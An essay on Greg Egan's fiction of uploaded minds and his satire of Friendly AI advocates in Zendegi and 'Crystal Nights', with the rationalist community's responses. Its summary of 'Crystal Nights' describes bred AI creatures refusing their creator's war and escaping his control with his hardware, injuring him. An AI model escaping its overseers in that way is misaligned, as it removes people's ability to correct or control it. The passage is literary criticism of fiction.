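# Greg Egan's fiction of uploaded minds and his satire of Friendly AI advocates

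## Uploaded minds in Permutation City and Diaspora

Greg Egan is an Australian science fiction writer, born in Perth in 1961. He took a degree in mathematics and worked as a computer programmer, mostly in support of medical research. He told Russell Farr in the *Piffle interview* (1997) that he had been writing full-time since 1992. In his novels *Permutation City* (1994) and *Diaspora* (1997), he works out what it would mean for a person to be software, in more technical detail than is usual in fiction. Some early advocates of AI safety recommended his books, and Egan later satirized such advocates in the novel *Zendegi* (2010) and the story "Death and the Gorgon" (2024).

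An upload is a person's mind run as software after a sufficiently detailed scan of the brain. The idea has long appealed to transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond human biological limits. Many of them also expect superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. One route they imagine is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one, and so on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, co-founded the nonprofit Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000 to work on what he calls Friendly AI, a superintelligence built so that its goals are good for humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) argued that such a machine would have to want to be Friendly, because nobody could control a self-modifying mind by force. The people around the blogs Overcoming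 Bias and LessWrong, where Yudkowsky wrote, are known as the rationalist community, and many of them worry about AI risk.

### A Copy and its original

*Permutation City* (Egan, 1994) calls an uploaded mind a "Copy". The story opens in June 2045, when Paul Durham wakes in a sunny bedroom and works out that he is the fifth Copy the flesh-and-blood Durham has made of himself. Much of the prologue describes the engineering behind Copies.

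A clinic scans Durham's body and brain, and a computer runs a model based on the scan, with the most detail in the neurons. If a neuron had caffeine receptors when scanned, its counterpart has simplified ones that do the same job, so coffee makes the Copy alert. Digestion is modelled more crudely, and chewing and taste follow rules of thumb. The room is cruder still. The software traces light rays backwards from the Copy's simulated retinas to determine what to draw, and when he turns his back on a Bosch poster, the software reduces it to a single grey rectangle.

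The Copy runs on a cubic metre of optical crystal with over a billion processors, in a basement whose location he doesn't know because the work went to the lowest bidder. Even so, he thinks seventeen times slower than a living brain. A relative who slows down to spend an afternoon with a Copy loses about half a week, so most send video recordings instead. The richest Copies run at this same speed. The critic Ross Farnell points out in *Attempting Immortality* (2000) that poorer Copies end up in "slow clubs", where they fall even further behind the outside world.

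A Copy can switch itself off, which people in the novel call baling out. This isn't a right, because a Copy isn't legally human. The option exists only because international software standards require it. Ninety-eight per cent of Copies are made from people who were very old or terminally ill, and 15 per cent of those still bale out, usually within hours. Among Copies of the young and healthy, who know that their originals are still living outside, the rate is 100 per cent. Durham's first four Copies each lasted less than fifteen minutes of their own time. For the fifth, he has paid someone to disable the option. When the Copy tries to bale out, the lever on his simulated parachute comes off in his hand, and inside the pack he finds a note in which Durham hopes that he will accept the situation "with dignity and equanimity".

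Durham consented to all this, in a sense. But he consented while he could still expect to be the man outside, and the Copy realises that he had secretly taken comfort from that the whole time. So the person who agreed and the person who has to live with it are different people from the scan onward, although they share every memory up to it.

Copies can also edit their own minds, which makes it harder to say who survives. One poor Copy, who calls himself Peer, changes his model brain and his remembered past until almost nothing remains of David Hawthorne, the man he was copied from. He eventually gives up the idea that one "real" person lasts through the changes. Farnell concludes that if the Copy is a different person, anyone who pays for a scan to live forever gets a replacement and still dies.

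### Counting to ten in the wrong order

Durham has experiments to run, so he needs a Copy who stays. In them, the Copy counts to ten while the Durham outside changes how the computer produces the Copy's mental states.

Over ten seconds, the Copy passes through successive states s₀, s₁, s₂, ..., sₙ. In an ordinary run, the computer works out each state from the one before. In the reversed run, it computes sₙ straight after s₀, then fills in the rest backwards. By the clock in Durham's study, the first new state to exist is one in which the Copy has just finished counting and remembers all the earlier numbers. The Copy cannot notice anything strange, because his memories at each moment are part of his state at that moment, and each state contains the same information as it would in an ordinary run. State s₅ includes a memory of s₄ whether or not the computer has computed s₄ yet.

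*Dust*, a reader's critique on a University of York website, objects that nobody could calculate the final state, "complete with memories", without first calculating the states that gave rise to those memories. In *The Dust Theory*, a Q&A he posted on his own site in 2007, Egan agrees that jumping straight to the final state is almost certainly impossible. He wrote the scene that way because it was the simplest way to dramatise the idea, and he offers a repair. The computer could work through the intermediate states in some obscure encoding, reach sₙ, and only then produce the ordinary versions in reverse. This would make the scene possible, but the Copy would arguably have already lived through the ten seconds in the normal order, in code that no onlooker could read.

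The larger problem, as Egan also concedes, is that the result is determined in advance. The initial state and the rules fix what the Copy will report at the end, so he would say "I felt nothing odd" whether his experience had flowed smoothly or he had experienced nothing at all during the scrambled run. The Copy realises this himself in the novel. Egan's defence is that a man obsessed with the question might try it anyway, in case something surprised him.

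### From the experiment to the dust

Durham draws a huge conclusion from these trials. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A Copy is conscious, because the model does what a brain does.
2. The order in which a computer produces its states makes no difference to what the Copy experiences.
3. Neither does the place. The states could turn up on machines scattered across the world.
4. So a series of states makes up one mind simply because the states fit together as a pattern.
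5. Random events throughout the universe (the "dust") contain every such pattern somewhere. Every possible mind therefore exists already, with no computer to run it.

Dust theory holds that a mind exists wherever its states can be found as a pattern, in whatever order or place they occur. Durham acts on this theory by selling rich Copies places in a simulated universe. He runs its first moments on real hardware and trusts that the rest will exist as patterns in the dust. Egan recommends an essay by the roboticist Hans Moravec that contains essentially the same idea.

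The inference is weakest between the third step and the fourth. In every trial, a computer calculated the Copy's states by a fixed rule. Durham varied when and where the calculation happened, but he never removed it. In the dust, no rule produces the states and events only happen to match them, so the trials are not evidence about the dust either way. Some readers have told Egan that a sequence of states can be conscious only if there is a genuine causal relationship between them. Egan answers that dust theory denies there is anything more to causality than correlations between states. That view is coherent, but Durham has to assume it, because having a Copy count to ten can't establish it. Even that assumption may not be enough. Someone who thinks causes are just regularities still requires the regularity to hold generally, and in the dust it holds only among events that somebody has picked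 because they fit.

Durham's confidence also comes from his own past. He remembers being a Copy, being shut down, and then waking up somewhere else with another explanation for his memories. This bothered the cryptographer Hal Finney more than the metaphysics did. In a mailing list post, *Re: Permutation City*, Finney (2000) complained that Durham arrives at the theory through personal experience. The complaint seems right, since a man with delusions would have the same memories.

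Durham has a plan to prove himself sane. He will start his universe in a "Garden-of-Eden" configuration, a state that no earlier state could have produced under the universe's rules. If he later finds himself inside and can trace history back to that state, he will know that it is the only history that accounts for him. The mathematician Yair Glasner found a flaw in this plan, which Egan added to his page in 2009. Let R be the rule that turns each state of the universe into the next. By a theorem of Edward Moore and John Myhill, a system of this kind has Garden-of-Eden states only if there are also two different states H₁ and H₂ with R(H₁) = R(H₂). Someone who lives in the state after H₁ can't tell in general whether H₁ or H₂ came before it. Durham's proof therefore fails because a universe with a Garden-of-Eden state may have more than one possible history leading to its present.

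Egan himself takes the theory "not very seriously", although he has never heard a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. His objection is empirical. If every arrangement of dust that contains an observer were real, observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber those in a world of uniform physical laws by billions to one. The laws we see are uniform and far simpler than they would need to be for us to survive as observers, so the theory is probably false. Geoff Smith had made much the same argument in *Re: Permutation City* (2000), part of the discussion that Finney joined.

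The argument is good but incomplete. "Billions to one" assumes some way of counting arrangements when there may be infinitely many, and Egan admits that he never managed to make his dissatisfaction precise. A believer could also reply that our orderly past is only a memory, and that the dust contains plenty of false memories. But anyone who makes that reply loses their reason to trust the physics and neuroscience that made uploading seem possible.

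### The Autoverse

Egan deliberately gave the novel an ending that goes against the pure theory. Durham's universe also contains the Autoverse, a simulated chemistry with its own simple and consistent laws. A programmer named Maria designs a planet and a primitive organism for it. Over an immense stretch of simulated time, the organism's descendants evolve into intelligent creatures, the Lambertians. They can explain their world without human creators, and when their account of reality conflicts with the humans' account, theirs starts to prevail. Farnell focuses on how the Lambertians differ from the Copies. A Copy imitates a human body through a patchwork of shortcuts, while the Lambertians are products of their world's laws at every level and are not modeled on the human form.

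Egan's main regret about the book is that he treated this experiment uncritically. Some years after publication, he concluded that anyone who did such a thing would have to be "utterly morally bankrupt", because evolving intelligence from micro-organisms requires billions of sentient creatures to struggle and die. Our own ancestors went through this, but Egan thinks that gives us no right to inflict it on others. He applies the same argument to real research. He has no objection to breeding small specialised programs, but if someone bred and killed millions of sentient ones to create the first AI, he says, that AI "would have every right to despise its creators". He returned to this theme in his later story "Crystal Nights".

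Six years earlier, Yudkowsky had also opposed evolving an AI, but for a different reason. He wrote that blind selection for skill at chess, run on a big enough computer, might produce a superintelligence, but probably not a Friendly one. He was concerned about what the resulting AI might do to humans, while Egan was concerned about the AIs that selection would eliminate.

### A mind with no original

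*Diaspora* begins in 2975, when uploading is long established. Most people are "citizens", conscious software that lives in computer networks called polises. Some minds live in robots, and some humans, the "fleshers", still have organic bodies. The opening chapter, *Orphanogenesis* (Egan, 1997), describes how Konishi polis grows a citizen who has no parents and was never scanned.

The starting point is a mind seed, a string of instruction codes that works like a genome. It has a billion fields of six bits each, so every field holds one of 64 codes. The numbers come from DNA, which is read in groups of three letters with 64 possible combinations. The human genome is about a billion such groups long. The polis founders made the first seeds by translating DNA, roughly, into software.

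Some fields fix the architecture that all citizens share. Others set traits such as temperament, with known effects. Nobody has tested changes to the rest. When the conceptory, the non-sentient program that creates citizens, makes an orphan, it picks the traits at random and tries random codes in a thousand of the untested fields. In most cases, predicting what a new code will do would take the same computation as growing the mind.

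The seed develops like an embryo. Its first instructions fill a block of memory with overlapping waves of numbers, until different regions have different patterns. Identical copies of the seed then spread through the block, and each skips to a different part of its instructions depending on the pattern around it, much as cells with the same genes form a head or an abdomen. Networks form, and streams of meaningless pulses help prune them.

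Then the orphan starts to take in images and words from the polis library. By the thousandth round of growth it has symbols that can set one another off, so that "lion" brings up "antelope" with no lion in view. By the two-thousandth it can hear its own words and has a simple stream of consciousness, but it doesn't know that it exists.

The orphan in Diaspora gets its idea of itself from other people. In a public square it meets three citizens and sees a fourth figure, which moves whenever the orphan wants to move. It calls this figure Yatima, and even learns to say "I", which Egan describes as "just grammar, not self-awareness". To predict what the others will do, it builds small models of their minds, including their beliefs about each other. At a display where robots nudge an asteroid off course, Yatima flies ahead of the rock to show everyone that it will go straight, and the rock swerves.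 The orphan now has to represent a Yatima who was wrong about what other people knew. Its model of Yatima's beliefs matches everything it believes, so its mental network drops the duplicate and links the symbol for Yatima to its whole mind. "I know what I'm thinking," Yatima says. On its 5,023rd check, the conceptory finds that the mind meets every criterion for self-awareness, and hands over control.

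Once Yatima is a citizen, nobody can alter Yatima without consent. The deepest level of the polis software enforces this, even when a citizen has gone mad and is too damaged to ask for help. Durham's Copy had no rights, and his original could sabotage his only exit. Konishi goes to the other extreme, and Egan is open about the harm this can do. He says less about the hour before citizenship. The conceptory may terminate an orphan that develops badly at any point until the last check, by which time the orphan can talk, play and get bored. This is a small, careful version of the experiment that Egan came to regret in the Autoverse, and it is excusable only if self-awareness is the right place to draw the line.

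The citizens also live about 800 times faster than fleshers. The polis clock in the chapter counts in tau, which citizens treat roughly as we treat seconds, and it reads about 23.4 trillion some nine centuries after the founding. If it started at the founding, it has ticked a little over 800 times a second, which fits that figure. A live view of lions on the savanna looks frozen to the orphan, and it needs half a megatau to learn ten thousand words, which is about ten minutes for a flesher.

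### What Egan expected of real machines

Egan told Marisa O'Keeffe in January 1998 that he was fairly sure there would be conscious software in his lifetime. It might be a complete simulation of a lizard, and people might argue about whether it was conscious, just as they argue about animals. But he admitted that *Permutation City* had glossed over the difficulty of scanning a person. A scanner would have to find trillions of connections between billions of neurons and measure the strength of each, and perhaps also record which genes were active in every cell. He thought that even after computers were powerful enough to run a copy of a human being, it could take fifty more years before anyone could make one.

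He expected human-level minds to take longer. Later that year he told Carlos Pavón that computers would be as conscious as any human once they had the same built-in tools, flexibility and breadth of education, which "might take a century or more". His forecast therefore leaves a long period in which simple conscious programs exist but none can speak up for itself. He worried that we might make software suffer before we knew that it could, and he thought it would be a horrible irony if laboratories gave up animal experiments for simulations that suffered just as much. He added that we were a very long way from that point.

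### Too human, and how Yudkowsky read the books

Readers have complained that Egan's posthumans are still too much like us, and the opening of *Diaspora* offers some support for this. Inoshiro, one of the three citizens in the square, teases the orphan as an older child would. Egan had tried hard to avoid this likeness. He told O'Keeffe that the worst mistake would have been to make the characters too similar to people of the twentieth century, and he told Pavón that nobody who could reshape themselves at will would spend century after century "just imitating us". Within the story, the likeness comes partly from Konishi's founders, who took their first mind seeds from human DNA.

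Yudkowsky's version of the complaint is about ability. Transhumanists had been arguing over Egan's ideas for years by the time he wrote. Damien Broderick (1996), in *Re: Upload rehearsal?*, had passed on to Egan a mailing-list question about whether a finite universe contains enough dust for Permutation City to grow forever. In an appendix to *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky recommends two of Egan's novels. He calls *Quarantine* (1992) excellent, especially for its treatment of technology that forces loyalty on a human brain. He describes *Diaspora* as "chiefly useful for dissipating future shock" and adds, "No transhumans appear." By "transhuman" he means a mind substantially more able than a human one, and he evidently didn't think the novel's citizens qualified, although they live 800 times faster and can rewrite themselves.

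Yudkowsky recommended the book to get readers used to strange futures, not as a model for Friendly AI or as a warning. Egan's reply to Pavón doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection, because it is about what posthumans would care about, while the objection was about how intelligent they would be. Egan answered it later, when he claimed that any mind capable of abstract reasoning can in principle understand whatever any other mind can.

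The book may still have influenced Yudkowsky more than the appendix suggests. He refers to AIs as "ve", "ver" and "vis", the pronouns that Egan uses for the citizens of Konishi, though he doesn't credit anyone for them in his glossary. He also imagines a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would act as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system and do whatever people asked within certain "citizenship rules". It would refuse, for example, to upload somebody against their will. Yatima has similar protection in Konishi, where the underlying software makes some wrongs impossible. But Konishi's operating system has no mind of its own, whereas Yudkowsky's would be the most powerful mind in existence.

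## How Zendegi mocks a Friendly AI project, and how its targets responded

A year after he condemned the Autoverse experiment, Egan published *Crystal Nights* (2008), a story about a man who carries out something like it. Daniel Cliff made his first billion from a social network for children under four. He now owns the fastest processor in the world, a crystal five centimetres square that runs on light, and he wants to use it to breed conscious AI. He thinks whoever succeeds first will be unstoppable, and he calls the contest a "race to decide between Godhood and enslavement". He wants allies who can think millions of times faster than he can.

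### Breeding minds by famine

Over dinner, Daniel tries to hire Julie Dehghani, whom he considers the best AI researcher of her generation, but she turns him down. She tells him that evolution works through failure and death, and that huge numbers of sentient creatures suffered on the way to *Homo sapiens*. Daniel says that part of her job would be to minimise the suffering, which shocks her more than if he had never thought about it. He asks whether she isn't grateful to exist, despite her ancestors' suffering. She is, but nobody inflicted that suffering on purpose, and humans couldn't have come into existence any other way, whereas Daniel could wait. When he insists that only his method will produce AI in her lifetime, she admits that he may be right, but she would still rather spend a thousand years and do it properly.

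Daniel also argues that if he doesn't do it, someone with worse intentions will. Julie asks how his project would stop this "hypothetical bin Laden of AI". The winner of his race could stop everybody else, but this works only if he is right about the race, and Julie mocks his belief in it. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God, because a believer gains eternal life if God exists and loses little if he doesn't. The modern version of Pascal's Wager, Julie says, is "sucking up to as many Transhumanists as possible" in case one of them turns into God. Daniel has made the same kind of bet, for a prize so large that he hardly asks how likely anyone is to win it. By 2010, one of the highest-voted comments on LessWrong quoted Julie's joke.

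Daniel hires a less scrupulous programmer, Lucien Crace, and together they breed crab-like creatures called Phites in a simulated world. When one group learns to dissect a live member of a rival group and copy its breathing organs, Daniel keeps both groups and erases ten million other Phites. Later, to get the survivors to develop language, he and Lucien blight their crops, then offer new food that they can get only by planning and working together. Hundreds of millions of tribes starve. Daniel tells himself that their hunger is shallow, like the reflex that pulls a hand out of a flame. Then he looks through an alphabetical list of the things Phites talk about and finds that the only entry under G is grief.

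Daniel ends death in the simulation that night. But he has no room for a growing population of immortals, so he makes the Phites sterile. He also runs software called the Thought Police to suppress ideas he doesn't like. When he introduces himself to a Phite named Primo, Primo asks why he didn't leave the job to his grandchildren if he couldn't yet build the machine he needed. Daniel replies that he needed allies for the coming war. The Phites want no part in it. They work out the physics of our universe, create a small universe of their own and escape into it with the crystals, leaving Daniel with burns to sixty per cent of his body. Lucien, who took the job for the money and never believed in the war, leaves to study particle physics. He expects that a private universe will one day cost about as much as a private island, so nobody will bother to fight over this one.

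Egan therefore gives reasons against Daniel's treatment of the Phites, but he uses invented physics to get rid of the race Daniel is afraid of losing to someone worse. A reader who shares that fear will find little to change their mind. The moral objection depends on the Phites being able to suffer, not on the invented physics.

Readers argued about that in the comments on *BSFA nominee* (2009), a round-up of opinions on the story from Vector, the British Science Fiction Association's magazine. One reader, Abigail, objected that Egan takes the suffering for granted. She argued that animals need pain because a slug can't check how well it is doing, whereas a program can read its score. Others answered that the Phites have no score to read. They live or die by the laws of their world, as we do, and could have evolved pain for the same reasons. This reading fits the story better, because Daniel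 selects by famine and erasure. But Abigail is right that Egan assumes without argument that a simulated creature can feel something.

A more common complaint in the Vector discussion was that Daniel is a cartoon. The critic Karen Burnham loved the story but doubted that people so unstable run billion-dollar companies. A reader called Matt thought Daniel's instability weakened the story's warning, because if only a lunatic would do what Daniel does, everyone else can ignore it. Readers later made similar complaints about *Zendegi*.

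### How side-loading works

One of Daniel's competitors sells a service called AfterLife. Dying clients give heart-to-heart interviews to software, which builds avatars that can talk to their relatives after the clients die. Daniel finds it cheesy. Two years later, Egan wrote a novel about a dying man who wants something similar and a scientist who tries to do it well.

Egan's *Zendegi* (2010) takes place in Iran in 2012, during the fall of the religious government, and again in 2027 and 2028. The title, Persian for "life", is also the name of a virtual world that millions of people use for games and business. Nasim Golestani, an Iranian computer scientist, runs it. In 2012 she is living in exile in the United States, where she combines thousands of brain scans of zebra finches into a simulation of the pathways that produce their song. The simulation eventually sings like an adult bird. Its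 electrical activity doesn't match that of any real finch on file, but the statistics all fall within the normal range for the species.

Side-loading starts from a model like this and pushes it towards one individual:

1. The Human Connectome Project, an effort to map the wiring of the brain, scans thousands of dead organ donors and combines the results into one map.
2. Nasim turns parts of the map into a working simulation. At this stage it is a generic human brain, an average of many people.
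3. A living person lies in an MRI scanner and responds to images and memories while the scanner records what their brain does.
4. Nasim trains the generic model until it responds as that person did.
5. She puts the trained model into Zendegi as a "Proxy", a character that the computer runs.

Her first human subject is Ashkan Azimi, the captain of Iran's football team, who replays matches in his head while she scans him. Virtual Azimi has the captain's motor skills but none of his personality, and fans love playing with him. T. S. Miller, who reviewed the novel for the online magazine Strange Horizons, says that Azimi's contract doesn't allow his personality to be copied and that the science is nowhere near good enough to do it.

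A Copy inherits even the memories and habits that nobody thought to ask about, whereas a Proxy picks up only what the prompts bring out and gets the rest from the donors. *Permutation City* glossed over how hard it is to scan a person, but that difficulty drives the plot of *Zendegi*, where nobody can make a full upload and side-loading is the best substitute. The blogger Wyrd Smythe (2022), in *Egan: Zendegi*, sometimes wondered whether Egan was rejecting his older books, but decided that Egan still thinks the goal is reachable and was showing how hard it would be. That reading fits what Egan was saying in the 1990s.

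### A father by Proxy

Martin Seymour is an Australian journalist who came to Iran to report on the 2012 elections and stayed. In 2027 his wife, Mahnoosh, dies in a car accident, and he then learns that he has terminal cancer. Their six-year-old son, Javeed, was already afraid that his parents would abandon him. Martin worries about who will shape the boy's values, since even his closest friends in Tehran don't share all of his. He asks Nasim, a relative of his wife's, to make a Virtual Martin that Javeed can visit in Zendegi.

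Martin tests the Proxy by entering Zendegi in his son's avatar, so that it thinks he is Javeed, and deliberately misbehaving. The Proxy overreacts so badly that Martin is appalled and abandons the plan. After his death, Nasim has second thoughts about the whole method. She still considers it a noble goal to upload a complete person, but not to "squeeze some abridged, mutilated person through the first available aperture". The novel's last line is "If you want to make it human, make it whole."

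Egan prepares for the word "abridged" early on. In the first chapter, Martin makes a mess of transferring his record collection to MP3s. Later, Nasim's colleague Mike wants to write software that shortens Melville and Proust by cutting every word readers wouldn't remember, so that they can feel "just as Prousty in two hours". A bad copy of Proust harms nobody, but Virtual Martin might be able to notice what he has lost.

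The failed test doesn't establish the moral of the book, though. Even if the Proxy had been patient and kind, Nasim would still have made a mind that might be conscious, with parts of a person missing, and given it a single job it couldn't refuse. The Cis-Humanist League, an activist group in the novel, objects to this because it holds that nobody should create conscious software that can't control its own destiny. Creating a perfect upload and forcing it to babysit would also violate that principle, but it would satisfy "make it whole".

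The closing line is also vague about how complete a Proxy must be. Virtual Azimi is far less complete than Virtual Martin, yet Nasim is confident that he isn't conscious, so making him wrongs nobody. The danger begins somewhere between the two. Miller describes Virtual Martin as neither fully human nor fully not human, but he and Egan offer no way to tell when a Proxy has crossed from one to the other.

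Nate Caplan, the millionaire who funds the work on Martin, is one of the characters Egan makes fun of, but he sees the problem early. He asks Nasim what she will do if the work fails, and whether she is prepared to "put your botched creation out of its misery".

### Caplan, Churchland and the Godlets

Caplan first turns up at Nasim's door in 2012. He tells her that his IQ is 160 and that he is in perfect physical and mental health, and offers her half a million dollars on the spot. He wants to be the first person she uploads once the technology works. As she pushes the door shut, he calls out that she can always reach him through his blog, Overpowering Falsehood, "the number one site for rational thinking about the future".

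LessWrong's discussion of the novel began in 2010 with the post *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book* (SIAI was the Singularity Institute). The post quotes a review that identifies the novel's blog as Overcoming Bias, which Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had set up with Yudkowsky. Egan's change from "bias" to "falsehood" in the blog's title is unkind, because people look for bias in themselves but usually see falsehood in others. The reviewer thinks Egan wants us to contrast Caplan, who wants to live forever, with Martin, who wants to bring up his son. Miller isn't sure the contrast is that clear, since Martin may also be afraid of dying.

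Egan also mocks Churchland, a billionaire whom uploading enthusiasts have convinced that he will soon come back to life as software. Churchland then hears about the Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project, which promises that a chain of self-improving AIs will produce "a being of truly God-like powers" within weeks or even hours. This being would end war, disease and death, and would probably take apart most of the solar system to build itself a computer. Churchland decides to entrust his fate to it. Like Daniel Cliff, he wants to get there before his rivals, though he doesn't plan to do the work himself. He says it would be far worse if an enemy got there first, and asks people to imagine the superintelligence that Al Qaeda would create.

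Nasim's explanation for Churchland's change of heart is the most serious idea in the satire. She thinks the uploading enthusiasts lowered his standards by getting him used to treating obstacles as "mere technical problems" that wouldn't affect the timetable. Believing in a machine that would solve every technical problem at once then seemed reasonable to him only because his standards had already dropped.

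The Project gets Churchland's money. Fifteen years later, a spokesman called Esch announces that it will have a "Class Three Emergent Godlet" within five years. He says the Benign Superintelligence will control the planet two or three hours later and will need only seconds to reorganise human affairs into their optimal state. Nasim calls the Project "Bullshit Squared". Churchland dies without his artificial God, and the Project turns five billion dollars into "padded salaries and empty verbiage". The reviewer in the LessWrong post found it unclear whether the Project's staff are swindling Churchland or have fooled themselves.

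### How close the parody comes

Much of this comes straight from Yudkowsky. "Benign Superintelligence" is thinly disguised Friendly AI, the chain of Godlets is recursive self-improvement, and the solar-system computer resembles his Sysop. The speed of the AI's progress also comes from him. In late 2008, while Egan was working on the novel, Yudkowsky and Hanson held a long debate on their blog about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, or "foom", which Hanson doubted. They did agree about cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later, and the collected debate includes a post by Hanson called "We Agree: Get Froze".

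The parody departs furthest from its original when an interviewer asks Esch how he can be sure that the machine will be good. Esch concedes that computers built by humans make mistakes, but says each Godlet will "by definition" surpass the last "in both intelligence and benignity". Yudkowsky had been arguing against this since at least 2001. If greater intelligence brought goodness with it, Friendly AI would not be needed as a separate project. Yudkowsky later included "AIs are not automatically nice" in a list of claims that he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to deny, and Caplan (2016) agreed with that one.

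Esch's speech has some basis in Yudkowsky's views. Yudkowsky did expect a machine that truly wanted to be Friendly to keep wanting it as it rewrote itself. But he thought people would have to get the first machine right and might easily fail. Esch promises the good outcome without mentioning this difficulty. He also promises a ruler who will arrange everyone's life for the best, whereas the Sysop was mostly supposed to do what people asked.

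Egan also criticizes the Project for wasting money that could have gone to real science. In the novel, it competes for funds with the Human Connectome Project, whose brain mapping eventually produces something useful, unlike the Godlets. This waste is the worst harm the Project does to the world. Yudkowsky feared nearly the reverse, that somebody would succeed and get the machine's goals wrong.

### What LessWrong made of it

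The reviewer in the LessWrong post argues that Egan always turns characters whose views he dislikes into "puppets or strawmen", and that he is too nice to be nasty and not a good enough mimic for mockery, so his targets won't feel much pain. The reviewer also found the choice of target ironic, because Yudkowsky had called *Permutation City* the best science fiction book ever written.

Most of the people who replied seemed more amused than hurt. One thought that Egan's early novels had probably helped inspire the Singularity Institute, which would make him partly responsible for what he was mocking. Another doubted this, because those books contain uploads but hardly any artificial intelligence. A reader who had finished *Zendegi* found the portrait funny and almost flattering, and couldn't imagine Yudkowsky taking it personally. One commenter didn't defend the community, and suggested that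 if a factual book about its beliefs were published as science fiction, reviewers would complain that it was exaggerated.

The commenters also speculated about the model for Caplan, who is a rival of the Bootstrap Project in the novel. He shares a surname with Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, so one commenter took him for Hanson, or for a mixture of economists from the university, and read the rivalry as Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky. This fits the plot better than reading him as Yudkowsky, but the likeness is still loose, since Hanson is a professor and the character is a ruthless millionaire.

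The most thoughtful reply came from a commenter who had read the book and was puzzled that Egan seemed to be calling Friendly AI advocates crazy while warning that brain-like AI was morally dangerous and could go horribly wrong. Similar worries had helped draw many of those advocates to the subject. The commenter suspected that Egan knew the community only from a distance, and that a phone call or a visit to a meetup would have shown him how much he and its members agreed on.

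They would have agreed that nobody should make minds carelessly. But in "Crystal Nights" and *Zendegi*, as with the Autoverse, Egan worries mainly about the created minds, not their makers' safety. The two halves of the novel are also less at odds than the commenter thought. Egan mocks the Bootstrap Project for its promises, but it can't be guilty of making a mind carelessly because it never makes one. He saves his moral criticism for Nasim, the heroine, who comes closest to doing so.

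The charge of strawmanning fits Esch, who confidently asserts something Yudkowsky had spent years denying. It fits Caplan less well because, although he is vain and ridiculous, he pays for Martin's Proxy and asks Nasim about the botched creation long before she is ready to face the question.

### Reviewers and later critics

Literary reviewers were more interested in Iran and Martin's family than in the satire. *Russell Letson reviews Greg Egan*, a warm review in the magazine Locus, lists the "rich nerd" and the movement for AI deities among the novel's rival agendas, along with conservative mullahs and bombers. Letson treats them as complications in Martin's search for a substitute father. Gizmodo's *With "Zendegi," Greg Egan plunges us into the techno-future of Iran* calls the novel's world "beautiful, brilliant". But the British magazine SFX, in a review on GamesRadar+, calls the book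 a "tepid meditation on fatherhood and Middle Eastern democracy" and says the opening pages about vinyl records read like a parody of a boring way to start a novel.

People who dislike the rationalist community have been keener on the satire. On awful.systems, a forum where many of them gather, someone posted *Greg Egan's 2010 novel, Zendegi, has a few scenes satirizing rationalists*, a selection of the passages about Caplan, Churchland and the Godlets. One commenter called the book prescient, since Egan wrote it before the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had won over people as famous as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Another would have expected Egan to be a rationalist and was very glad he wasn't.

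Egan saw early that an idea from a few blogs could attract rich backers, but his picture of the technology has proved less accurate. Miller observes that in the novel's late 2020s, hardly anyone seems to believe in thinking machines any more, and the most impressive artificial minds are characters in a game.

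## Egan's arguments against forecasts of superintelligence, and the replies

Egan also argued his case outside fiction, mostly between 2008 and 2011. In April 2008 the Australian philosopher Russell Blackford wrote a blog post, "Transhumanism still at the crossroads", about whether the word "transhumanist" had picked up too much baggage. In the comments, Egan called the label "a useful filter to identify crackpots" and advised anyone who didn't want to sink with "the whole drooling sub-Nietzschean mob" to find a better name for their philosophy. The post drew 185 comments, some by prominent transhumanists. In *On the baggage of transhumanism*, Blackford (2009) recalls that Egan was arguing from a worldview very close to Blackford's own. Egan gave his reasons in an interview with Blackford, conducted later in 2008 and published in the magazine Aurealis in August 2009.

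### Ideas that break no laws

In the Aurealis interview, Egan says that every science fiction writer glosses over technical difficulties, because the aim is to tell a story and not to make a sober prediction. An "SF-grade" idea only has to avoid obviously violating the laws of physics and logic. He complains that many transhumanists treat any such idea they like as practical and perhaps imminent.

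An advocate of uploading had emailed Egan to say it was criminal that not every intelligent person in the world was working on uploading. The emailer argued that immortal software would have no serious problems, so anyone who failed to hasten it had blood on their hands. Egan favours universal immortality, but he found this "stupendously naive". He thought that if cheap uploading arrived in ten years, the upheaval could easily kill more people than a century of ordinary violence.

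Egan doesn't rule out uploading. In 2009 he told David Conyers that expecting it within a hundred years might be absurd, but that it was just as absurd to imagine people flourishing for ten thousand years without becoming as robust and flexible as uploading would make them. So he disagrees with the enthusiasts about when it will happen and how confident they should be.

Blackford replies that transhumanism doesn't need a timetable, since someone can favour enhancing people's bodies and minds without expecting a superintelligence. That is a fair defence of the movement, but Blackford concedes most of Egan's point, because he also doubts the more dramatic forecasts.

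Yudkowsky's case is harder to dismiss. He told the mathematical physicist John Baez that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so it should be physically possible to build a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours. That argument is SF-grade in Egan's sense. But he also argued that evolution made human intelligence by modifying the brains of apes, and that it would be surprising if the first result were the best possible design. This gives some reason to expect that better minds can exist, but no indication of when they might arrive. When Baez asked about the timescale, Yudkowsky answered that he had no logical way of knowing it and was reluctant to make one up.

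Egan's earlier caution about AI is also a reason to doubt his later confidence. According to io9's *Greg Egan Talks Upcoming Books And The Potential Downsides Of Artificial Intelligence*, he said before *Zendegi* came out that conscious software was so far off that it was hard to tell realistic prospects from "pure fantasy". If so, it is hard to be sure that superintelligence is a fantasy. By 2011 he was calling the scenarios that worried Yudkowsky "immensely unlikely", which is also a forecast and needs its own support.

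### Improving the improver

Egan told Blackford he was amazed by the idea that we should hand the planet to a benign superintelligence as quickly as possible. The main argument, he said, was that otherwise a malign one would enslave us. Either kind would grow from a "seed AI" by recursive self-improvement until it was "effectively omnipotent". Egan had enjoyed this idea in Vernor Vinge's novels, but he said people who considered it overwhelmingly likely in real life were "waving their hands at close to the speed of light". In *Zendegi*, the Bootstrap Project makes the same promise.

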